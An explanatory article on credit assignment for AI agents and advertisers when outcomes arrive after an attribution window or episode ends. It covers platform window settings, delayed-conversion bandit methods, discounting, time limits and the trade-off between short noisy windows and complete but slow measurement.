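# Credit assignment for AI agents whose actions pay off after the attribution window closes

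## What an attribution window is and how agents receive credit

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later outcome. AI developers face it whenever they train an agent, a program that takes actions and learns from their results, and companies face it when they want to know which advertisement brought in a sale. Both usually stop counting outcomes after a set time. The attribution window is advertisers' term for the period after an action during which outcomes can still be credited to it.

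Suppose a mattress company gives an AI agent a budget to buy advertising, and scores the agent on sales within seven days of a click. The agent runs two campaigns at the same cost. One offers a discount to people who have been looking at the mattress already, and it brings 100 sales in the first week and none afterwards. The other introduces the mattress to people who are not shopping for one. Twenty of them buy in the first week, and another 180 buy over the next six months, as their old mattresses wear out. The introduction sold twice as many mattresses as the discount, but it scores 20 against the discount's 100, and an agent that learns from those scores will move its budget to discounts. (The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.)

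A sale is one kind of conversion, which is the outcome an advertiser wants, usually a purchase or a sign-up. The usual way to credit a conversion is last-click attribution, which gives all the credit to the last advertisement the buyer clicked before converting. Marketers also distinguish performance advertising, meant to produce an immediate measurable response, from brand advertising, meant to build lasting preference. The discount is performance advertising and the introduction is closer to brand advertising, so a seven-day window favors the discount.

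Attribution doesn't show whether a sale would have happened anyway. Suppose 70 of the 100 discount buyers would have bought that week at full price. The discount caused only 30 sales, but last-click attribution credits it with all 100. An action's incrementality is the difference between the outcomes with it and the outcomes that would have happened without it. Advertisers measure incrementality with a holdout, a randomly chosen group that does not see the advertisement. A holdout still needs a window, because somebody has to decide when to stop comparing the two groups.

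### The windows that platforms use

Default windows on the largest advertising platforms range from 1 to 30 days, and Google's click window is the longest. According to Google's *About conversion windows*, Google Ads by default records a conversion within 30 days of a click, 3 days of an engagement with a video advertisement, or 1 day of a view. Advertisers can set the click window from 1 to 90 days, depending on where the conversion data comes from.

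Amazon Ads' *Attribution methodology* describes a "last-touch" rule for its Amazon Attribution product, under which the most recent click gets the credit if the purchase follows within 14 days. Amazon Ads also calls last-touch credit with a 14-day window its standard for campaign reports. Independent sellers seem to be an exception. *Explained how does Amazon attribute ad sales*, a guide from the software company Intentwise, lists a window of only 7 days for them on the ad format called Sponsored Products, and 14 days for "vendors", the firms that sell to Amazon wholesale.

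In January 2021, while preparing for Apple's iOS 14 requirements, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, shortened its default reporting window from 28 days after a click and 1 day after a view to 7 days and 1 day (*Preparing our partners API endpoint changes*, 2021). That April it stopped supporting the 28-day options in those reports (Meta, 2021). The clearest statement of the current default comes from a practitioner, Jon Loomer, whose *How the Attribution Setting works in Meta Ads Manager* gives 7 days after a click and 1 day after a view. Since 2025 advertisers have also had an "incremental" setting, which uses a model's prediction of whether an advertisement caused the conversion to steer ad delivery (Jon Loomer, *How Meta Ads Attribution Works in 2026*).

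A platform decides which event starts an attribution window as well as how many days it lasts. In March 2026, Meta changed what counts as a click after marketers had complained for years that its totals almost never matched those in Google Analytics, according to the trade publication PPC Land (*Meta rewrites click attribution rules finally aligning with Google Analytics*, 2026).

These settings affect optimisation as well as reports. Google states that its automated bidding optimises for the window the advertiser picks. Meta's documentation also describes the window as an input to optimisation, and according to Jon Loomer, the default setting steers advertisements towards users whom Meta expects to convert within a week of a click or a day of a view. The mattress company's arrangement is therefore ordinary, since automated systems already choose who sees an advertisement and optimise for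 conversions within a limited window.

It is also hard to discover that a window is too short. Google advises advertisers to consult a report on the lag between interactions and conversions before choosing a window. But that report includes only conversions within the current window, so an advertiser with a 7-day window can't use it to see who buys in the second week. Lengthening the window later doesn't add the missed conversions. In Google's worked example, someone interacts with an advertisement on March 1, the advertiser cuts the window from 30 days to 10 on March 7, and the person converts on March 13. When the advertiser raises the window to 20 days on March 16, the March 13 conversion stays uncounted.

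### How an agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. In the standard vocabulary, which Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out, an agent takes an action, the action changes the agent's environment, and the agent may then receive a reward, which is just a number. The rule by which the agent chooses its actions is its policy. One complete run of the task is an episode. The return from step *t* is the sum of the rewards from that step to the last step of the episode, *T*:

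$$Z_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

Here *r* is the reward at each step, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. The sum ends at *T*, so it leaves out any reward that would arrive later, whatever the value of γ.

It can be hard to tell which actions produced a high return. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which an agent picks between two actions at every step and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a particular square. Only the first choice affects whether the agent gets there, but a successful agent has made several choices and cannot tell from the reward alone which one mattered. It has to learn this from further attempts.

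Developers commonly train language-model agents without making this distinction. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, describes the usual arrangement as a single reward at the end of the episode, for instance for solving the problem or completing the task. GRPO, a widely used training method, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the model succeeds in two attempts out of eight, the average is 0.25. Before rescaling, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a successful attempt gets a credit of +0.75, and every token in a failed one gets −0.25. Useful and pointless steps in the same attempt therefore get the same credit.

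Over many attempts this can still work, because useful actions turn up more often in the successes. It works less well as episodes get longer. Zhang puts a single piece of mathematical reasoning at roughly 500 to 30,000 tokens, and an agent's episode at 10 to 100 or more turns, routinely totalling 100,000 tokens or more. One wrong tool call in the third turn can make the whole episode fail, and the dozens of correct actions after it then get the same penalty as the mistake.

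### Dividing an outcome and missing one

People use "credit assignment" for two problems that need different solutions. The first is how to divide credit for a recorded outcome among the actions that came before it. The second is how to assign credit when the outcome comes after the attribution window closes and so is not recorded.

An example from Amazon Ads contains both. A customer clicks a video advertisement on May 1, a display advertisement on May 12 and a search advertisement on May 13, then buys on May 17. Besides its standard rule, Amazon Ads offers several other ways to split the credit. Applied to this purchase, with the 14-day window kept in place, they give:

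| Rule | Video, May 1 | Display, May 12 | Search, May 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last touch | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| First touch | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Equal weight | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Position-based, 30/70 | 0 | 30% | 70% |

The choice of rule determines how the display and search advertisements divide the credit. The video gets no credit under any rule, because its click came sixteen days before the purchase. If the customer had waited until June, none of the three advertisements would have received credit, and the sale would not have appeared in the report.

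Even a complete log of actions and outcomes may not be enough to determine whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with a small construction that carries over easily to advertising. In the advertising version, there are two types of shopper in equal numbers, and the log does not distinguish them. The agent happens to show its advertisement to every type A shopper and no type B shopper, and everybody buys. If type A shoppers needed the advertisement and type B would have bought anyway, showing it to everyone rather than no one raises sales by half the number of shoppers. If type A would have bought anyway and the advertisement would have put type B off, showing it to everyone lowers sales by the same amount. The log is identical in both cases, so telling them apart takes an experiment or a further assumption about who saw the advertisement and why.

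When outcomes come too late to be recorded, which statisticians call censoring, a better rule for dividing credit doesn't help because the missing purchases aren't in the log. On day seven, the log of the mattress company's introduction campaign shows 20 sales, and it would show the same 20 if the other 180 people were never going to buy. Any method that learns from that log alone must treat both cases alike, however well it traces credit among the actions inside the window. Telling them apart requires information from outside the log, such as results from a longer wait or a reason to expect the later sales.

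A longer window misses fewer outcomes, but it delays the result and makes credit harder to divide because each outcome has more possible causes. With a 30-day window, the video advertisement of May 1 would also be eligible for credit, along with anything else the customer clicked in those weeks.

An advertising window normally opens at each click or view, so every advertisement gets the same number of days. A training episode, however, ends for all its actions at once. An action in the first turn has the whole episode to produce results, while an action in the last turn has almost no time, even if its effects last the longest.

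### How long agents work and how long effects take

Agents now complete much longer tasks than a year or two ago, but longer tasks may not bring slow effects within reach of the reward. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures task length by how long the work takes a human expert. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure in March 2025 was about an hour, and horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months.

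The doubling time is more certain than the 27-hour horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, which is still less than two working weeks.

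These hours exclude time spent waiting for results. An agent might design and place the mattress campaign in an afternoon, but the last buyers would still take six months to arrive. A developer could in principle keep the episode open until then. But at METR's rate, time horizons would more than triple in those six months, so the model would probably have been superseded by the time it could learn from the result.

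Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers have more trouble using it for work that has no clear or prompt test of success, and picking a new research direction is one example. This account comes from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. That result concerns judgement more than delay, because the staff could score a design without waiting months for its effects.

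Proposals for handling late outcomes differ over what an agent should get credit for, and when. Defenders of short windows and quick measures argue that prompt, plentiful feedback helps a learner more than a complete count that comes too late to act on. Advocates of incrementality care more about cause than window length, and would credit an agent only with outcomes that would not have happened without it. Marketing modellers try to estimate carryover, the part of an action's effect that arrives in later periods, often with adstock, a running total of past advertising that fades by a fixed fraction each period. Many researchers in reinforcement learning would let the episode run until the outcome arrives, then assign credit to the early actions that led to it. Others would reward the agent early, using an estimate of the late outcome. This estimate might come from a statistical model based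 on early signs or from a judge who rates the action's future value.

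## How a short window changes what an agent learns to prefer

An agent that repeatedly picks one of several advertisements, and learns only from the results of the ones it picks, faces a bandit problem (named after the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine). Bandit problems are the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, because showing an advertisement to one person doesn't change the choices available for the next. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (Vernade, Cappé and Perchet, 2017) adds two features of real advertising to the problem: conversions arrive late, and the agent stops counting them after a while.

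In their model, an action leads to a conversion with probability θ. The conversion arrives after a random delay, and τ(m) is the share of conversions that arrive within *m* steps of the action. If the window closes after *m* steps, the agent never learns about the rest. The rate of recorded conversions is therefore

$$\theta \cdot \tau(m)$$

and the agent's estimate settles on this product, however much data it collects. Anyone who hasn't bought by the time the window closes counts as a failure. Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, describe a similar practice at Twitter, where advertising models treated every example as a failure until a success arrived. They note that this tends to make a model underestimate success rates.

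An underestimate doesn't have to lead to a bad choice. Suppose 5% of the people who see one advertisement buy, 8% of the people who see another buy, and in both cases 40% of the buyers do so within the window. The recorded rates are 2% and 3.2%. Both are far too low, but the better advertisement still comes out ahead. When all actions share one delay distribution, the window multiplies every θ by the same number, so the ranking survives. (The agent may still spend too little. If an advertisement pays for itself at a conversion rate of 4%, both are worth buying and neither appears to be.)

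### When delays differ between actions

The two advertisements now have different delays. One reminds people who have already looked at the product. Of those who see it, 5% buy, and 90% of these buyers do so within seven days. The other introduces the product to people who don't know it. Of those who see it, 8% buy, but only 40% of these buyers do so within seven days. We assume that the advertisements caused these purchases, which in practice would take a holdout to establish.

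| | Reminder | Introduction |
|---|---|---|
| People who eventually buy (θ) | 5% | 8% |
| Share of buyers within seven days (τ) | 90% | 40% |
| Recorded conversion rate (θ·τ) | 4.5% | 3.2% |

An agent that learns from the seven-day records picks the reminder and gives up three purchases for every hundred people. More data won't help, because records from ten times as many people would only strengthen the evidence that 4.5% is higher than 3.2%.

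The ranking reverses whenever the faster action's proportional advantage in τ is larger than the slower action's in θ. In this example, 90% of the reminder's buyers buy within the window, against 40% of the introduction's. That is a ratio of 2.25, while the introduction's true conversion rate is only 1.6 times the reminder's. A longer window could rank the two correctly without catching every buyer. It would have to cover at least 56% of the introduction's buyers, and this threshold would rise to as much as 62.5% if the longer window also caught the rest of the reminder's buyers.

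Real conversions arrive late enough for this to matter. Much of the research on delayed conversions uses logs published by Criteo, an advertising company. Vernade and colleagues report that 35% of conversions in Criteo's data came within an hour of the click and about 13% came after more than two weeks. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui, Morishita and colleagues, 2020) reports a recount that found 30% within an hour, half after more than a day and the same 13% after two weeks. *MTL-MHOL* (Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) uses a Criteo sample in which 45.6% came within a day. All these figures are shares of the conversions Criteo recorded, so they leave out any purchase that came too late for it to record.

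Delays can reverse a ranking only if they differ between actions, however long they are. Yasui and colleagues plotted the delays of individual campaigns from Criteo and from Dynalyst, a Japanese advertising service, and the curves have clearly different shapes. They picked campaigns with different average delays, though, so the plots can't show how common such differences are. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) reports broader evidence from Google that the delay distribution is different for each advertiser and can change over time. A single advertiser's conversions need not follow any standard curve, even if conversions pooled over all advertisers appear to follow a simple exponential one.

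The differences may also be systematic. Manegueu, Vernade and colleagues (2020) say in *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* that customers typically take longer to buy more expensive products, which also bring in more money. If so, a short window favors cheap products over expensive ones. They give no measurements to support this remark about e-commerce, and none of these papers reports how often a window ranks the wrong advertisement first.

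### Correcting for the delay

An agent that knows the delay distribution can correct its estimates. The correction that Vernade and colleagues use keeps the count of conversions as it is, and adjusts the number of attempts by which the agent divides it:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\text{conversions recorded so far}}{\sum_i \tau(\min(a_i, m))}$$

Here *a* is the number of steps since each use of the action. Each use adds to the denominator only the share of its conversions that should have arrived by now. Suppose half of all conversions arrive within a day and 80% within a week, and the window is a week. An agent showed an advertisement to 1,000 people a week ago and to another 1,000 yesterday. It has recorded 40 conversions from the first group and 25 from the second. Dividing the 65 conversions by 2,000 gives 3.25%, while dividing them by 800 + 500 gives the true rate of 5%. This correction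 matters even when all actions have the same delays, because without it an advertisement the agent began using yesterday would look worse than an equally effective one it has used for a month.

The correction makes the agent's estimates less precise. If a window catches only 40% of conversions (τ(m) = 0.4), the agent has to multiply its recorded rate by 2.5, which also multiplies the random error by 2.5. When conversions are rare, it needs roughly 1/τ(m) times as many attempts to reach the precision it would have if the window caught every conversion. That is two and a half times as many at 40% and ten times as many at 10%. Vernade and colleagues prove an upper limit on regret, the reward an agent loses compared with always choosing the best action, and this limit also grows in proportion to 1/τ(m).

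A larger difficulty is that the method assumes the delay distribution is known and is the same for every action. Ktena and colleagues summarise the defence of this assumption, which is that an advertiser can estimate the distribution from past data. But past data usually mix all the advertisements together. Suppose an agent shows the reminder and the introduction to equal numbers of people, and a later study finds that 59% of all the buyers bought within seven days. Dividing both recorded rates by 0.59 gives 7.6% for the reminder, which is too high, and 5.4% for the introduction, which is too low, so their order is still wrong. Dividing each rate by its own τ would recover the correct 5% and 8%, but this requires data on the introduction's buyers from well beyond the seventh day.

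As with the mattress company's log on day seven, the agent can't tell from the recorded rate how many purchases are missing. It would see the same 3.2% if 8% of people bought and 40% of those purchases came inside the window, or if 32% bought and 10% came inside it. Manegueu and colleagues give the extreme case, in which an action that always leads to a conversion, but infinitely late, produces the same data as an action that never does. If delays follow a known curve, the agent can use the timing of the conversions inside the window to extend the curve past it and estimate how many are missing. That is risky if individual advertisers' delays follow no particular curve, as at Google. Badanidiyuru and colleagues point out that, under one earlier method, the same records could fit either a high conversion rate with long delays or a low rate with short ones.

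Manegueu and colleagues' method requires less knowledge of the delays. They let each action have its own delays and assume only that the share of conversions taking longer than *m* steps is at most *m* to the power −α. With α = 1/2, for example, at most 10% of conversions take longer than 100 steps. Their algorithm, PatientBandits, adds an allowance for missing conversions to its estimate for each action, so it keeps trying actions that may look bad only because their conversions arrive late. In the long run, its regret is within a constant factor of what it would be without delays. But when α is below 1/2, so that very late conversions are common, delays raise the worst-case regret, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid this. The algorithm must also be given α, or a conservative estimate of it, in advance.

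PatientBandits works because conversions in this setting count whenever they arrive. Under a seven-day window, waiting would not help, since the introduction's recorded rate would still be 3.2% after six months. Methods that predict late conversions from click data also leave out any that arrive after the window closes. At Google, Badanidiyuru and colleagues split the attribution window into several periods and trained a separate model to predict the conversions still to come after each one. Their main model could then learn from recent clicks, using predictions in place of conversions that had not yet arrived. On data from mobile app advertisements, this reduced prediction loss by 8.6% compared with training only on clicks whose windows had closed. A model with complete records from the start, which is impossible in practice, would have reduced it by 9.1%, so the method removed nearly all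 of the extra loss caused by delays within the window.

Newer work still relies on outside knowledge. *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (2026) describes methods for delayed conversions as relying on the delay distribution, a limit on its tail, or the age of each interaction. Waiting for the missing outcomes also slows learning. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) considers a recommender system whose main reward is a user's engagement with an item over 60 days. The system has no complete reward to learn from in its first 60 days, however many recommendations it makes. In a review of earlier theory, *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) reports that the unavoidable loss of reward from delay depends on the average delay of the best action, because an agent that has found that action no longer needs to wait for the outcomes of the others. The loss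 is therefore greatest when the best action is slow to pay off, like the introduction.

### Discounting as a gradual window

An attribution window cuts outcomes off all at once, while the discount factor, γ, lowers their weight gradually. A reward that arrives *d* steps after an action has weight γ to the power *d*, so if each step is a day the weights are:

| | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days |
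|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-day window | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| γ = 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.04 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| γ = 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| γ = 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

A discount factor of 0.9 is for most purposes a short window, and even a factor of 0.99 discounts heavily over months. In the mattress company example, the discount campaign led to 100 sales and the introduction campaign led to 200, of which 180 came late. If those late sales arrive at one a day, no window cuts them off, and γ is 0.99 per day, each campaign is worth about 96 sales after discounting. The introduction campaign sells twice as many mattresses, but discounting cancels its whole advantage. With γ at 0.98, the agent would prefer the discount campaign.

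With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a dollar that arrives in a year is worth less than three cents today. A company may have good reasons to prefer a sale today to a sale next year, but hardly by that much. Developers usually discount for other reasons. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) explains that a discount factor below 1 keeps the return finite when a task has no end. The paper adds that developers commonly keep it below 1 even for tasks of fixed length, to give priority to short-term rewards.

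The effect also depends on the length of a step. An agent that takes a hundred steps a day with γ at 0.99 weights a reward one day away at 0.37 and a reward one week away at less than 0.001. If developers let an agent act more often but leave γ unchanged, they unintentionally shorten its horizon.

### Ending an episode early

A training episode usually has a time limit, and a limit does no harm if the task really ends there. But developers also set limits for convenience, to restart the agent from many different situations, and then the task would have continued. Pardo and colleagues argue that a common mistake is to treat such a limit as a real ending. Many learning methods estimate the value of a situation, meaning the return the agent can expect from that point on. For a task that continues past the time limit *T*, the value is

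$$v(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, G_{t:T} + \gamma^{T-t}\, v(s_T) \,\right]$$

where *G* is the discounted sum of the rewards up to the limit and *s* is the situation at a given step. The second term is the value of whatever follows the limit. If the software leaves it out, the agent learns as if nothing after *T* had any value, and it has no reason to do anything whose benefits come later. The usual arrangement for language-model agents, a single reward at the end of the episode, leaves it out too, unless whoever sets the reward puts an estimate of later effects into it.

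Pardo and colleagues showed the difference in a small experiment where an agent started at a random square on a grid with two goals, one worth 50 points and the other 20. Each move lost the agent one point, and the episode ended after three steps. An agent trained in the standard way always went for the nearest goal. When training also counted the estimated value of the square where the agent stood at the time limit, it learned to go for the goal worth 50, even from squares more than three steps away. It could do this because some episodes began close to that goal, so the agent learned that those squares were valuable and, in later episodes, that the squares leading to them were too.

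A simulated hopping robot that knew how much time was left in its 300-step episodes learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This gained a little distance but would have led to a fall if the simulation had continued. Throwing itself forward is the best policy when nothing after step 300 counts. When training included the value of later steps, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

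A short episode therefore doesn't have to make an agent short-sighted, as long as the agent can estimate what comes after the episode ends. Pardo and colleagues caution that reliable estimates require enough experience of the situations concerned. The robot had plenty, because hopping at step 200 is much like hopping at step 50. The estimate is much harder for the mattress company's agent, because none of its seven-day episodes includes a purchase in the third month. Training on more of them would never teach the agent what an introduced customer is worth on day eight.

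### Four errors in credit

The introductory advertisement shows how late benefits can be lost, and late harms can be lost in the same way. Even if the log contains every outcome, a late outcome can be wrongly credited to a more recent action, or an effect can be spread so thinly over people or channels that nobody can trace it.

An action looks better than it is when its harm comes after the attribution window closes. Suppose a hard-selling advertisement brings in 100 sales in its first week, and 40 of the buyers return the product in the third week. A seven-day window still counts 100 sales, so an agent that learns from it would rank this advertisement above a quieter one that made 70 lasting sales. The agent learns to favor actions with quick benefits and delayed harms. Badanidiyuru and colleagues note that earlier methods for delayed conversions assumed that a counted conversion would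 stand, although customers return goods and advertisers discover fraud. They propose counting a conversion as +1 when it happens and as −1 when the advertiser withdraws it. This works for withdrawals inside the window, but counting the third-week returns would require a longer one.

Clinical trials have the same problem. As *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) notes, some side effects take longer to appear than others. The delay then depends on the outcome, so the outcomes seen so far aren't a fair sample. They may make one treatment look too good and another too bad, so that the better treatment has the worse record for a time.

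Lancewicki and colleagues also work out how long an agent has to wait. If delays have nothing to do with outcomes, the delay term in their bound is about the time it takes for half of the results to arrive, since the half that has arrived resembles the half that hasn't. If delays depend on outcomes, the agent may have to wait until the share of results still missing is small compared with the gap between the best action and the next best. For a gap of three percentage points, as between the reminder and the introduction, the bound uses the time by which 99.25% of results have arrived. They prove that no algorithm can do much better in general.

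A complete log can still misplace credit by assigning a late outcome to a more recent action. Of every 1,000 people who see the introduction, 80 buy, 48 of them after the first week. Suppose half of these 48 click a reminder shortly before they buy. Last-click attribution then credits the reminder with 24 purchases that came from the introduction. The agent therefore undervalues the introduction and overvalues the reminder. A longer window would not change this, because the reminder would still be the last click. Last-click attribution can also be built into an agent's training data. Google's conversion model, for instance, was trained on data that credited every purchase to the user's most recent ad click.

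Theorists have studied a harder version of the problem, in which the agent receives only the sum of the rewards that arrive at each step and can't tell which actions produced them. Lancewicki and colleagues cite work showing that an agent can still learn under these conditions if it knows the expected delay.

Effects can also be spread too thinly to trace. Pignatelli and colleagues observe that as environments grow more complex, each action affects a smaller part of the outcome. If a million people see a video about the mattress, and it raises each person's chance of buying this month from 2% to 2.01%, the video sells an extra 100 mattresses on average. But the number of purchases among a million such people varies by about 140 from chance alone, so the extra 100 would not stand out even if the company recorded every sale on time. If some buyers ordered online after a search and others went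 to a shop, the effect would be further divided among channels that may keep separate records.

A randomized comparison solves this only if it is very large. With a million people in each group, the measured difference between the groups would typically be off by about 200 purchases, twice the size of the effect. Each group would need nearly 16 million people for the effect to be twice the typical error. Waiting longer could make the comparison noisier, because purchases unrelated to the video would keep arriving.

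## The case for short windows and quick measures

The mattress company's agent undervalues its introduction campaign because it stops counting sales after seven days. People who favor short windows know that these windows miss sales. In *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, Lewis, Rao and Reiley (2015) call the usual cut-offs "almost certainly 'wrong'", since any later sale that an advertisement causes should count towards its return. The three economists, who ran advertising experiments at Yahoo, still use windows of one to four weeks because random variation in unrelated purchases eventually hides the effect as the window gets longer. An agent can't learn from an effect that it can't distinguish from chance, and waiting for late sales delays every decision that depends on them.

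### Why sales are so noisy

*The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) provides the main evidence, from 25 field experiments with large American retailers and financial firms, covering $2.8 million of online advertising. Most reached millions of customers and compared people who could see the advertisements with a holdout group. The median confidence interval for return on investment (profit after the cost of the advertising, as a percentage of that cost) was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a campaign that appeared to break even might have lost half its cost or made a 50% profit. Lewis and Rao conclude that an informative experiment can easily require more than 10 million person-weeks, such as five million people followed for two weeks.

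An earlier version of the paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013), gives figures for a typical retail campaign. Over two weeks the average customer spends $7, with a standard deviation of $75. The advertising costs 14 cents per person, and half of each extra dollar of sales is profit, so a healthy 25% return requires an extra 35 cents of sales per person. With a million people in each group, the measured difference between them would typically be off by 11 cents. That is precise enough to show that the advertising had an effect, but 11 cents of sales is about 5 cents of profit, or 38% of the advertising cost, so the company still couldn't tell a 25% return from a loss. With 100,000 people in each group, the typical error is 34 cents, about as large as the effect itself.

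Individual sales vary this much mainly because purchases are rare. At one retailer in the experiments, 95% of customers bought nothing in a given week, and the rest spent very different amounts. Cars are an extreme case. Lewis and Rao suppose that an American buys a new car every five years and that a manufacturer has 15% of the market. In an average month, 25 people out of 10,000 would buy one of its cars, and chance alone would typically move that number up or down by 5. An advertisement that raised sales by 5% would add about one buyer.

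Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even, and the median campaign would have had to be nine times larger to do so. None could distinguish a 10% return from breaking even. The advertisers were large, established firms, and Lewis and Rao caution that the results may not apply to small firms or new products, whose sales without advertising are lower. Johnson (2023), in *Inferno*, still describes the effects of online display advertising in general as tiny and says measuring them takes large-scale experiments.

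### How long a window to use

A longer window adds both effect and noise. If weekly noise has a constant standard deviation σ and is independent from week to week, some of it cancels out, so the total over *T* weeks grows only with the square root of *T*. The ratio of effect to noise is then proportional to

$$\frac{\Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}$$

where Δ is the advertisement's effect in each week. Suppose the effect halves every week, and take the first week's effect and noise as 1 each:

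| Weeks counted | Total effect | Total noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.41 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.73 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 1.99 | 2.83 | 0.70 |

The ratio peaks at two weeks. The third week adds a quarter of a unit of effect, too little to make up for the added noise. Lewis and colleagues derive the rule of thumb that another week reduces precision if its effect is less than about half the average of the weeks before it. For example, if an advertisement raised sales by 5% in the first week and 2% in the second, it would have to raise them by at least about 1.75% in the third to avoid reducing precision.

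The best window depends on how fast the effect fades. If the effect kept 80% of its strength each week instead of half, the ratio would peak at six weeks. But an advertiser that knew how fast the effect faded would already know most of what the experiment was meant to find out, so Lewis and colleagues describe their choice of one to four weeks as a judgment call.

The rule also assumes that effects fade steadily, but the mattress company's introduction campaign sells 20 mattresses in the first week and then about 7 a week for six months. With a week's noise again set at 1, the ratio falls from 20 to 19 in the second week, so an analyst who followed the rule would stop there. But the ratio recovers by the fourth week and reaches 38 by the end of the six months. For a campaign like this one, the long window is both more precise and more complete.

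### The cost of waiting

In 26 weeks, a company can run thirteen two-week tests, each building on the last, or one six-month test. During the long test, it keeps paying for advertisements that an early result might have led it to drop. Lewis and colleagues therefore consider a quick decision worth some loss of accuracy.

Developers of AI agents face similar delays on a smaller scale. According to *KLong* (2026), which describes a method for training agents on very long tasks, a single full attempt can take more than 12 hours. A developer who waited for full attempts to finish could update the model at most twice a day. The method instead cuts attempts off early and raises the time limit in stages.

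Another way to avoid waiting is to use a proxy, a quick measure that takes the place of the outcome that matters. Clicks are the usual choice in advertising. Lewis and colleagues put the response to a profitable display advertisement at between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 for clicks, and about a tenth of that for purchases. They accept that clicks are a poor measure of what advertising is worth, but argue that a firm choosing among similar advertisements can often assume that more clicks are better. A bandit algorithm can then learn from clicks which ones to show. (Meta has gone further and used clicks as the reward for a model that writes advertisements.)

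A proxy can lead to better decisions than the outcome it replaces. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) examines 15 Netflix experiments, with 50 variants in total, in which the company cared about plays but could also count clicks. Clicks were about six times more sensitive to changes in the product. About 60% of the variants had a statistically significant effect on clicks, compared with about 25% for plays. Chou calculates that choosing variants by clicks alone would have produced more plays than choosing them by plays alone, even with 25 million people per variant.

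This depends on the two measures moving together. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) found that random errors in the proxy and the long-term outcome were correlated in past experiments, so the two can seem to move together by chance. For instance, a group that happens to include more enthusiastic customers may score higher on both. Chou checked for this by splitting each experiment in two and comparing clicks in one half with plays in the other, and the relationship hardly changed. But both were measured during the same experiments, so the result supports using a sensitive proxy, not ignoring what happens months later.

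### Shorter horizons in reinforcement learning

Returns in reinforcement learning also tend to vary more over longer horizons. Suppose an agent takes a correct first step, has a 90% chance of getting each later step right, and earns a reward only if it gets them all right. It earns the reward in 35% of attempts if ten steps follow the first, but in only 4% if thirty do. In the other attempts, the agent gets no credit for its correct first step because it made a mistake later.

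In *From Outcomes to Actions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that this variation can grow exponentially with the length of a task. They also found that GRPO's group average reduces noise less on longer tasks. An agent that has just found a useful page is much more likely to succeed than one whose search failed, but GRPO compares both with the same average. Zhang cautions that the variance can't be calculated from task length alone, because it also depends on the baseline and on what the agent does.

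With limited data, an agent can do better by planning over a shorter horizon than the one that matters. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied agents that estimate from experience how their environment works and then compute the best policy for that estimated environment. They generated 1,000 small random environments, each with ten situations and two possible actions per situation. The true discount factor was 0.99, but the agents could shorten their planning horizon by using a lower one. The best planning factor averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, rising as the agents got more data.

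The reason is overfitting, which means learning accidents of the data as if they were real patterns. An agent with a discount factor of 0 simply takes the largest immediate reward, so if it knows the rewards, only one policy can look best to it. At a high enough discount factor, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could look best, depending on what the agent believes about the consequences of its actions. With so many candidates and little data, one of them is likely to look good by luck. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting loss, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

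$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}} - \gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

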